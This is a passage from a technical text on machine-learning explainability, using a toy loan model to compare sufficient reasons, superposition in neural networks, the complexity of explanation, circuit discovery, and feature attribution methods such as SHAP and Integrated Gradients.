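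Exact reasons can still be long. Shih and colleagues also compiled a naive Bayes model that predicts the party of US Congress members from 16 votes with 91% accuracy. The resulting diagram had 630 nodes and gave 30 minimal sufficient reasons for the prediction about one Republican. Even the two shortest listed nine votes each. Compilation is also hard in the worst case, and the upper bound on the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features.

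Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, showed that nobody needs the diagram to find a reason for a naive Bayes decision. Let $\Gamma$ be the margin by which the log-odds favour the decision, and let $\delta_j$ be the most that feature $j$ could reduce this margin by taking another value. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if all the others together cannot use up the margin:

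$$\sum_{j \notin S} \delta_j < \Gamma.$$

We find a smallest such set by sorting the features by $\delta_j$ and adding them from largest to smallest until the condition holds. Choosing the largest first works because each feature adds one to the length of the explanation. Sorting takes most of the running time, which grows in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ features.

The margin for q's refusal is 1.10. A high income would move the log-odds by 2.20 and a low debt would not move them, so low income is a sufficient reason by itself. The same method works for linear support vector machines if each feature has a known range. For the linear loan machine, with the ranges in the past records, a sufficient reason must include both q's income and q's debt.

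Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on 37 data sets. It never took more than 12 seconds to list all the minimal reasons for a decision, or the first million if there were more. A later version of the compilation method could handle only nine of the 37 models within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, after the researchers had converted the features to yes-or-no form. But the program listed an average of about 29,000 minimal reasons per decision, all equally valid. A bank that reports the shortest one tells the truth, but may give the applicant a narrow picture of what the model would accept.

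### When an arrow means a cause

A sufficient reason explains only the model's output, but a causal explanation tree is meant to describe the world, so it needs a Bayesian network whose arrows represent causes. Nielsen and colleagues assume that the direction of every arrow is known and that no two variables share a hidden common cause. They also assume faithfulness, which rules out cases where two effects cancel and make related variables look independent.

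Naive Bayes breaks the first assumption, because its arrows run from the lender's decision to the applicant's income. If we read the arrows causally, raising q's income would not affect the decision, and the probability of approval would return to its starting value of 0.5. That is wrong about the lender, because nobody's income depends on whether the bank later approves a loan. Entering a high income in the program gives 0.75, which correctly describes how the classifier responds to a new input.

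Learning the arrows from data may not settle their direction either, as the savings accounts showed. With three or more variables, some patterns do identify a direction. For example, if two unrelated variables become related once we know a third, then under the assumptions above, both arrows point to the third. Nielsen and colleagues note that learned networks often have some links without a direction, which an expert may need to supply.

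A hidden common cause can produce an arrow between two variables when neither affects the other. For example, a secure job may lead people both to open savings accounts and to repay loans. A causal explanation tree would then show the savings account as a reason for repayment because the graph is wrong, even though the calculation is correct. Adding a hidden variable to the network can account for the correlation, but somebody still has to work out what it represents. Shih and colleagues can compile tree-shaped classifiers with such variables and find exact reasons for their decisions, but these reasons include only the observed features.

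### Uncertainty is not transparency

"Bayesian" also describes models that have no readable graph, but whose parameters or functions have a probability distribution instead of a single best value. Naive Bayes can use such a distribution too. We estimated that 1/4 of approved applicants have low incomes. With only two approvals and no prior preference for any share, the central 90% of the distribution runs from 0.02 to 0.63, which shows how little we can learn from four cases. Using a distribution makes the model no easier or harder to read.

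A Gaussian process has a distribution over functions, which a kernel defines. For a new case $x$, let $k$ be the list of its similarities to the past cases, $K$ the table of similarities among those cases and $y$ their labels. If the labels contain no noise, the prediction and its variance are

$$m(x) = k^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = K(x,x) - k^\top K^{-1} k.$$

On the loan data, with approval as 1, refusal as −1 and the Gaussian kernel of width 2 from the previous section, the Gaussian process's prediction for q is −0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The prediction is the same as the support vector machine's score because both models give the past cases the same weights. For the applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 3, the prediction is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.00. The support vector machine approved this applicant, whereas the Gaussian process's standard deviation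 shows that the past cases provide almost no information about anyone so far from them.

That warning is useful, but it doesn't explain either prediction. The labels $y$ do not appear in the formula for the variance, so the uncertainty would be the same if the lender had reversed all four decisions. The prediction is still a sum of similarities, and it is as hard to interpret as the support vector machine's.

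A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights $w$, and it predicts by averaging over them, given the past data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

A program usually approximates the average with a limited number of sampled networks. If the networks disagree about q, a loan officer has good reason to check the application by hand. But the officer can't tell from the disagreement which features caused it, and explaining the average means explaining many networks instead of one.

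## Why deep networks are harder to explain

Even a single deep network is hard to explain because a full record of its computation is a long list of unlabelled numbers. In nearest-neighbour, support vector and Bayesian models, people can usually trace the numbers back to past cases or named variables. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. Some companies keep their models' weights private, but their own engineers can read every weight and still struggle to say why a network gave an output.

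Several properties of deep networks could make them harder to explain. They have many parameters and layers, their features share neurons, some components may take over when an analyst removes others, and training doesn't reward readable parts. We can examine these properties one at a time in small invented networks.

### Size and depth

Size alone doesn't account for why deep networks are harder to explain. Any model with a large number of parameters is impossible to work through by hand, but a linear support vector machine with a million features is still readable in parts, since each weight gives the change in the score for one unit of one feature. A nearest-neighbour model may store even more numbers, and the bank can still list the files that determined a result.

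Depth adds a difficulty of its own. Suppose that a network's only input $x$ is an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each layer has two neurons, which together compute

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

As income rises, $t$ climbs from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. Feeding the output of $t$ into a second copy of $t$ gives a zigzag with two peaks, because the first copy passes through every value twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, produce 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 neurons could produce at most 21, since each neuron adds at most one bend.

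The slope of the score, which helped to explain the Gaussian kernel machine, explains little here. It is correct at any income, but it holds over only about a thousandth of the range, and on the next piece more income has the opposite effect. We can still understand this particular network because every layer makes the same simple fold. The layers of a trained network generally do different things, and nobody has written down what each one is for. Trained networks may also have far fewer than 1,024 pieces, so the example shows only how complex a deep network with few neurons can be.

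### Features that share neurons

Inside a network, "feature" usually means a property that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French, rather than one of its inputs. A network would be easiest to read if each feature had its own neuron. Suppose that one neuron's value, $u$, measures how secure an applicant's job is, and another's, $v$, measures how steady their spending is. Two neurons with the values $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ would carry the same information, but each would respond to both features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rotation to show that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. An analyst who knows the rotation can undo it, but usually has to discover it first.

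In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own neuron. A small example has three features and two neurons. Each feature has a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big), \qquad w_3 = \Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\Big).$$

If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the two neurons hold the vector $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$. To recover feature $i$, the next layer computes $s_i = w_i \cdot h$ and replaces negative values with zero. The dot product of each direction $w_i$ with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −1/2.

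| Active features (strength 1) | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered exactly, but two features active together are each recovered at half strength, because each reduces the other's reading by 1/2. This matters more when features are often active together. If each feature is active in 5% of cases, independently of the others, two or more are active in only 0.7% of cases, but this rises to half of all cases if each is active half the time.

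The formula $f_i = \tfrac{2}{3}(s_i - \min_j s_j)$ corrects the half-strength values and gives the exact strengths whenever at least one feature is inactive. But when all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the neurons hold the same values as when none is active, so no method of reading them can tell the two cases apart.

The individual neurons are hard to interpret even when the features are recovered perfectly. The first neuron's value is −1/2 when only feature 2 is active, and also when only feature 3 is. To tell which feature is active, an analyst has to look at both neurons and know the three directions.

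Shi and colleagues also describe two features that share one neuron, where one raises the neuron's value by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. If each feature is active in 5% of cases, reading them back with ReLU captures about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear method captures only half, however rare the features are. Analysts often search for a feature by fitting a simple model, called a probe, to the neurons' values. A feature can therefore be present even if a linear probe for it scores poorly.

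### Superposition in theory and in trained networks

Theorists have mainly asked how wide a layer must be for its features to be readable. Shi and colleagues organise the results by how the reading is done, because the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose that there are $d$ possible features and at most $k$ are active at once. Leaving out constants and a factor of $\log k$, the required widths are

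$$m \approx k^2 \log d \ \text{ (one fixed linear map)}, \qquad m \approx k \log(d/k) \ \text{ (a search for sparse solutions)}.$$

Doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map, but only about doubles the width needed for a search. Both widths grow slowly with $d$, so a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons if few of them are active together. These results are for encodings that theorists design, and training may not find such encodings.

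A network needs more neurons to compute new features than to store them. Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute $d'$ new features, each of which is active when two particular input features both are. A layer can store the new features in a width proportional to $\log d'$. To compute them, a network design with a fixed number of layers and limited precision needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ if it must be able to compute any such set of features given suitable weights. For a million new features, ignoring constants, that is roughly 20 neurons to store them and 4,500 to compute them. A network built for one particular set may be smaller.

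In small models with known features, researchers can check directly whether training produces superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that networks gave some features a dimension of their own, stored others in shared directions and dropped the rest. The solutions included triangles like the one above. Showing that a trained network also computes with shared neurons has been harder. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which looked like computation in superposition.

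Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had also mixed a linear combination of the inputs into the target. The advantage disappeared when they removed this combination. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the clean target and found that the result depended on how training penalised errors. With squared errors, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the small network used the shared neurons, though only under some training objectives.

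The evidence from large networks is weaker because nobody knows their features in advance. One theory predicts that a language model's error falls in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is its width. A study of open models found a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But the study treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and looked for superposition only in the part of the model that produces the output, so it did not test the intermediate layers.

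Polysemantic neurons are common in trained networks, but they are weak evidence of superposition. They can arise by rotation or by chance, when random starting weights connect several features to the same neuron. People can also misjudge what a neuron responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the inputs that produced the highest values and found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model, compared with the other explanations. Some quantities in language models also follow curves or occupy several dimensions, so they don't fit the picture of one direction per feature.

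### Backup components and the aims of training

Backup components create a different problem, which mainly affects deletion tests. Suppose component A outputs an applicant's score $s$, which is never negative. Component B outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - a)$, where $a$ is A's output, and the network adds the two outputs. Normally A outputs $s$ and B outputs zero. If an analyst removes A, $a$ becomes zero, so B outputs $s$ and the total stays the same. Removing only B also leaves the total unchanged. An analyst who removes the components one at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the total to zero.

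Deletion tests fail in the same way when all of an applicant's nearest neighbours agree. But the bank can see that agreement before it deletes anything, whereas someone analysing a network has to find out which components can compensate for each other's deletion. With 1,000 components, there are 499,500 pairs to test, and a backup might involve more than two components. Anyone who could read the equations for A and B would see immediately that one backs up the other, so backup components are a serious obstacle only when the components are hard to read.

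Training does little to make them readable. The usual objective measures only the error in the outputs, so two networks with identical outputs get the same score. If there is no nonlinear function between two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, we can rotate the values between them with a matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in the next layer:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 R^\top)(R\, W_1).$$

If there is no nonlinearity between two layers, rotating the first layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. This is true even if one version has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes all the features across its neurons. If ReLU acts on each neuron between the layers, the rotation usually changes the outputs. Training may then favour some arrangements over others, but only because they reduce the error.

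Like deep networks, other models aren't usually trained to be readable. A support vector machine is trained to find a wide margin, whether or not anyone can read the resulting weights. This matters more in deep networks because training has to create the intermediate features, while in a Bayesian network a person usually chooses and names the variables.

Changing what training rewards, or how the neurons are arranged, can make neurons easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into smaller ones with fewer connections, keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. On symbolic logic tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy. But a preference for sparse activity doesn't reliably produce interpretable neurons. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that, under such a preference, features that share a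 neuron by chance can keep sharing it even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The computational cost of explaining an output

Another way to compare models is by how much computation it takes to answer questions about an output, ignoring the models' inner parts. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no features in this way. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts that test each feature at most once on any path. Perceptrons compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with ReLU layers.

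They consider four questions, which we can put in terms of a loan:

- **Minimum change:** can changing at most $m$ features reverse the decision?
- **Checking a reason:** do these particular features form a sufficient reason for the decision?
- **Minimum reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most $m$ features?
- **Counting:** if some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

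Their later study of nearest-neighbour models answers the first three questions for Hamming distance, so we can set the results side by side.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons | Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | Nearest neighbours, k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | P | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
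| Minimum reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | not covered | not covered |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, labelled "fast" in the nearest-neighbour table. For a problem in NP, a program can quickly check evidence for a "yes". For example, running the model once on a changed application shows whether the change reverses the decision. For a problem in coNP, a program can quickly check evidence for a "no", such as values of the other features that change the decision while the features in a proposed reason stay fixed. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class.

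$\Sigma_2^p$ combines the two difficulties. A program has to find a small set of features that works whatever values the other features take, and even checking one candidate set may be hard. #P covers counting problems, which theorists believe are harder still. These comparisons assume that the classes differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Perceptrons are easy to explain in most of these ways because each feature contributes separately to the sum. Sorting the features by how much each could move the score finds the smallest change that would alter the decision, much as it found the shortest reason for a naive Bayes decision.

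A network can make the effect of one feature depend on others, and a small one is enough to create a hard problem. Suppose that a building has rooms joined by corridors, and we want to post guards in as few rooms as possible so that every corridor has a guard at one end. Let $x_i$ be 1 if room $i$ has a guard. For each corridor, between rooms $i$ and $j$, the network has a neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_i - x_j),$$

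which is 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network approves a plan if these neurons add up to zero. Starting from a plan with no guards, the minimum change that wins approval is the smallest adequate set of guards. This is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues use in their proof.

Finding the minimum change is hard even in the guard network, which has one hidden layer, no superposition, and an obvious meaning for every hidden neuron. The obstacle described by the complexity results is therefore separate from the problem of unreadable neurons. Even if researchers learned to read every neuron in a large network, they might still be unable to find the shortest reason for a particular decision.

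The two studies do not cover support vector machines with curved boundaries, but we can derive a partial answer from the nearest-neighbour column. With yes-or-no features, the squared distance between two cases is their Hamming distance $h$, so the Gaussian kernel equals $q^h$, where $q = \exp(-1/2\sigma^2)$. Suppose there are $N$ past cases, some from each class, and each approved case has a weight of $N$ and each refused case a weight of 1. If $b = 0$ and the width $\sigma$ is small enough that $q < 1/N^2$, the nearest case outweighs all the more distant ones together, and any tie goes to approval.

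This machine always agrees with a one-neighbour model that breaks ties in favour of approval, so finding its minimum change is NP-hard. Standard training would not produce these exact weights, because it gives the two classes equal total weight. The argument shows only that a Gaussian kernel doesn't guarantee that explanations are easy to find.

### Deeper networks and typical cases

The table doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard with a few layers. To distinguish them, Barceló and colleagues treat the number of permitted changes as small and study how the remaining difficulty depends on depth. They use a hierarchy of complexity classes related to circuits of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Level $t$ corresponds to circuits of depth $t$.

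For networks whose weights have few digits, they prove that finding the minimum change with $3t + 3$ layers is at least as hard as any problem in level $t$ and belongs to level $3t + 7$. The problem therefore belongs to level 10 for six-layer networks ($t = 1$) and is at least as hard as anything in level 11 for 36-layer networks ($t = 11$). If the levels really differ, finding the minimum change is harder with 36 layers than with six. The bounds are too far apart to show whether it is harder with 12 layers than with six, and the result covers only the minimum-change question.

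All of these results describe the hardest cases, which may be rare in practice. The tests by Barceló and colleagues on one-neighbour models showed that general-purpose solvers can be fast even on NP-hard problems. Complexity classes can also make models look more alike than they are. Counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons, but the 2020 study shows that a fast program can approximate the count for perceptrons as closely as required. Under standard assumptions, no such program exists for multilayer perceptrons.

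An explanation that is quick to compute can also be hard to understand. A program could quickly find the shortest reason for a perceptron's decision, but that reason might list 600 features. Conversely, people usually consider decision trees readable, yet finding a minimum sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues accept that their complexity measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability, and that rankings depend on the question. With $k \geq 3$ and Hamming distance, nearest-neighbour models fall in the same complexity classes as neural networks on all three questions that both studies cover. But a bank using nearest neighbours can still name the past cases behind a decision, while a network has no equally simple list.

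### The difficulty of finding circuits

Some researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the part that produces it, called a circuit. They test a circuit by replacing the values of everything outside it. In the worst case, finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard as finding the shortest sufficient reason. For example, suppose a network's first layer copies the yes-or-no inputs, with one neuron for each, and an analyst treats only these copies as removable. The smallest set of copies whose values fix the output for one applicant, whatever values the other copies take, then corresponds to the shortest sufficient reason for that output.

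Such a circuit is the same thing as a sufficient reason, so checking whether a proposed circuit works is coNP-hard, and finding the smallest one is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced a more modest goal, the quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the network's behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal would break that behaviour. A program can find one by putting the components in order and removing them in blocks. The full network reproduces the behaviour, so if the empty circuit doesn't, removing one more component must cause a failure at some point in the order. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million components. However, the other components in the circuit may be unnecessary.

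*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that removing components one at a time can also stop too early. Its example is a network with six parts and two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. Part 1 copies $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 both output 1 when the inputs differ, and part 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output always equals $x_2$. Parts 1, 2 and 3 are enough to produce this output, and removing any one of them changes it. Removing parts 2 and 3 together has no effect, so part 1 is enough by itself, but an analyst who removes only one part at a time might conclude that all three are necessary.

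This can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues give conditions on the inputs and replacement values that guarantee this property. One pass through the components then produces a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. A different selection of components might still give a smaller circuit.

Some software can prove statements about a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. Given a network and a circuit, it checks whether their outputs ever differ by more than a set tolerance within that range. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of testing a circuit on sampled inputs, using four small image networks and 100 batches of images for each. The circuits' components were neurons in the digit network and image filters in the others.

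| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to those they had worked on. The proved circuits held across the whole range by construction, and were only slightly larger. But sampling took less than a second on average, while a proof took three to 50 minutes, even for these small networks. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models. A proof also shows only that a circuit's outputs stay close to the network's over the chosen range. It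 doesn't show what the circuit's neurons represent, and they may be as polysemantic as any others.

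## Tests of methods that explain a network from outside

The most widely used explanation methods relate a network's output to its inputs rather than looking for circuits inside it. They either rerun the network on changed inputs or calculate how steeply the output rises or falls as the inputs change. Most are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a score. Each of these involves a choice that can change the scores, and a reader can't tell from the scores which choice was made.

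### Four ways to score features

The input gradient is the slope of the output $f$ at the case $x$ as feature $j$ changes:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Like the slopes in the Gaussian kernel example, it is reliable only for small changes.

Integrated Gradients compares $x$ with a baseline case $b$. It averages the slope along the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and multiplies the result by the difference in the feature:

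$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt.$$

Somebody has to choose the baseline. For images, it is often an entirely black picture.

LIME draws artificial cases $Z$ from a distribution $\mu_x$ around $x$, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. The scores are the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mu_x}\big[(f(Z) - c - w \cdot Z)^2\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

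where $c$ is an offset and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The user chooses how widely to sample and how strong to make the penalty.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which earlier divided the credit for an output among past cases. Here it divides the credit among $p$ features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big].$$

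The value function $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ come from $x$ and the rest come from a randomly chosen baseline case $Z$. Most software estimates the sum by sampling. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

These methods can disagree even about a model with one feature. The ten-layer network from the previous section takes an income between 0 and 1, and the graph of its output is a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. At an income of 0.3, the output is 0.8.

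| Method | Choice made | Score for income |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | very small changes | −1,024 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline income of 0 | 0.8 |
| LIME | samples spread evenly from 0 to 1, no penalty | 0 |
| SHAP | baseline incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.3 |

All four scores are correct by their own definitions. The gradient is negative because a tiny rise in income lowers the output. Integrated Gradients is positive because the output, 0.8, is higher than the output at the baseline (0), and SHAP is positive because 0.8 is higher than the average output (0.5). LIME gives zero because the zigzag is symmetrical, so the best straight line through it is flat.

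### Attribution and counterfactual on the loan model

The linear support vector machine that we derived for the loan data has the score $(2 \cdot \text{income} - \text{debt} - 4)/3$, and it refuses q with a score of −1/3. For a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both reduce to the weight times the distance from the baseline. The average past case has an income of 3 and a debt of 2, which gives a score of 0. Relative to that baseline, q's scores are

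$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(3 - 3) = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = -\tfrac{1}{3}(3 - 2) = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The explanation attributes all of q's negative score to debt and none to income, even though raising q's income to just above 3.5 would reverse the refusal.

Both statements are true because they are based on different comparisons. The attribution compares q with the average applicant, who has the same income, so income can't account for any of the difference between them. The counterfactual compares q with a version of q who earns more. If q takes the zero to mean "my income doesn't matter", q will miss one of the two single changes that could lead to approval.

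A different baseline can reverse the attribution:

| Comparison | Income's score | Debt's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average past case (3, 2) | 0 | −1/3 |
| Average approved case (4.5, 2) | −1 | −1/3 |
| q with an income of 3.5 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Average past case, conditional version | −1/6 | −1/6 |

In the third row, the baseline is the counterfactual. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses such baselines to link the two kinds of explanation, because any feature that the counterfactual leaves unchanged then gets a score of zero.

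The last row uses a conditional value function, which averages only over cases that are plausible given q's known features. The usual value function combines those features with the other features of any past case, however unlikely the combination. Past applicants with a debt of 3 have an average income of 3.5, and the model's score for that debt and income is 0. Learning q's debt first therefore doesn't lower the expected score, but then learning that q's income is only 3 does. If income comes first, the drop is attributed to debt instead. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes half the drop to each feature (assuming a straight-line relation between income and debt).

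*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution, and reviews a dispute about it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation. It can even credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the usual version runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software ignores correlations, partly because its value function corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs.

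### When scores are no better than guessing

Attribution methods for networks have another problem besides a badly chosen baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output over the baseline cases. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties. The conditional version of SHAP isn't linear in the loan example, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

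The theorem has two further conditions. First, the inputs must be able to vary continuously around $x$, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one case outside is enough. Second, the family of models must be flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the neighbourhood and to continue as a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

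A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network uses only income, q earns 3, and the baseline consists of the four past incomes, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Two such networks output 0 at an income of 3 and −1 at each of the past incomes. Between 2.5 and 3.5, one network's output rises from −1/2 to 1/2, while the other's falls from 1/2 to −1/2. Completeness fixes the score for income at $0 - (-1) = 1$ in both networks, so the score can't show whether earning slightly more would help or hurt q.

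Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any rule that uses only the scores,

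$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, and always rejecting the first hypothesis gives 0 and 1. No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better combination than these. The scores could still be useful on some networks, because the theorem covers the worst case and the networks that people actually train might be easier.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They use the sign of the attribution to judge whether the output is rising at $x = 1$. For a range of baselines, the sign is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. These models are much simpler than a neural network.

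They add that every method recovers the behaviour of a linear model exactly. The loan example shows a small exception. Dividing debt's score by its distance from the baseline gives the correct weight of −1/3, but the same calculation for income is zero divided by zero.

Input gradients escape the theorem because they aren't complete. For sufficiently small changes, they identify perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but they reveal little about the rest of a network. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. They show that neither gradients nor counterfactual explanations are informative in this sense when the functions are restricted only to being differentiable, and that SHAP isn't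 informative for unrestricted decision trees. A perfectly accurate counterfactual for q can therefore leave almost every question about other applicants unanswered.

### Asking the model directly

If q wants to know whether an income of 3.6 would be enough, the lender can run the model with that income. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then querying the model until the answer is clear.

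They work out the cost for one such question, whether a feature affects the output at all within a distance $\delta$. The user tries $n$ random values of the feature and concludes that it matters if the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm. If the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

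$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect an effect with a probability of about 92%. But for ten features that may work together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Searching through all possible changes therefore takes far more queries than checking a particular one, which fits the earlier result that finding a network's minimum change is NP-complete.

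### Can an irrelevant feature score highest?

Researchers also disagree about whether Shapley values measure importance. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare them with minimal sufficient reasons. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for the output, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the output or to change it.

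One of their examples has four yes-or-no features, which we can treat as facts about a loan application. A model flags an application for a manual check if the applicant applied online and exactly one of three documents is missing. Suppose someone applies online with all three documents, so the model doesn't flag the application. The documents alone guarantee that output, so applying online is irrelevant to it. But if all combinations of inputs are equally likely, applying online has a Shapley value of 0.17, and each document has a value of −0.12.

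The 0.17 comes from situations in which we know only some of the facts. Applying online raises the probability of a flag by 3/16 when we know nothing about the documents, by 1/4 when we know that one is present, and by 1/4 when we know that two are. When we know that all three are present, it adds nothing. The Shapley value is the average of the four:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3}{16} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4} + 0\right) \approx 0.17.$$

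Only the last term describes the real applicant with the other facts in place.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value for any number of features from four up. They also show that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. They don't establish how often either happens. For five features, they show that at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions give a relevant feature a value of zero, though they describe such lower bounds as fairly loose. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of a companion paper by Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), *Explainability is NOT a Game*, which makes the same argument with a small decision tree.

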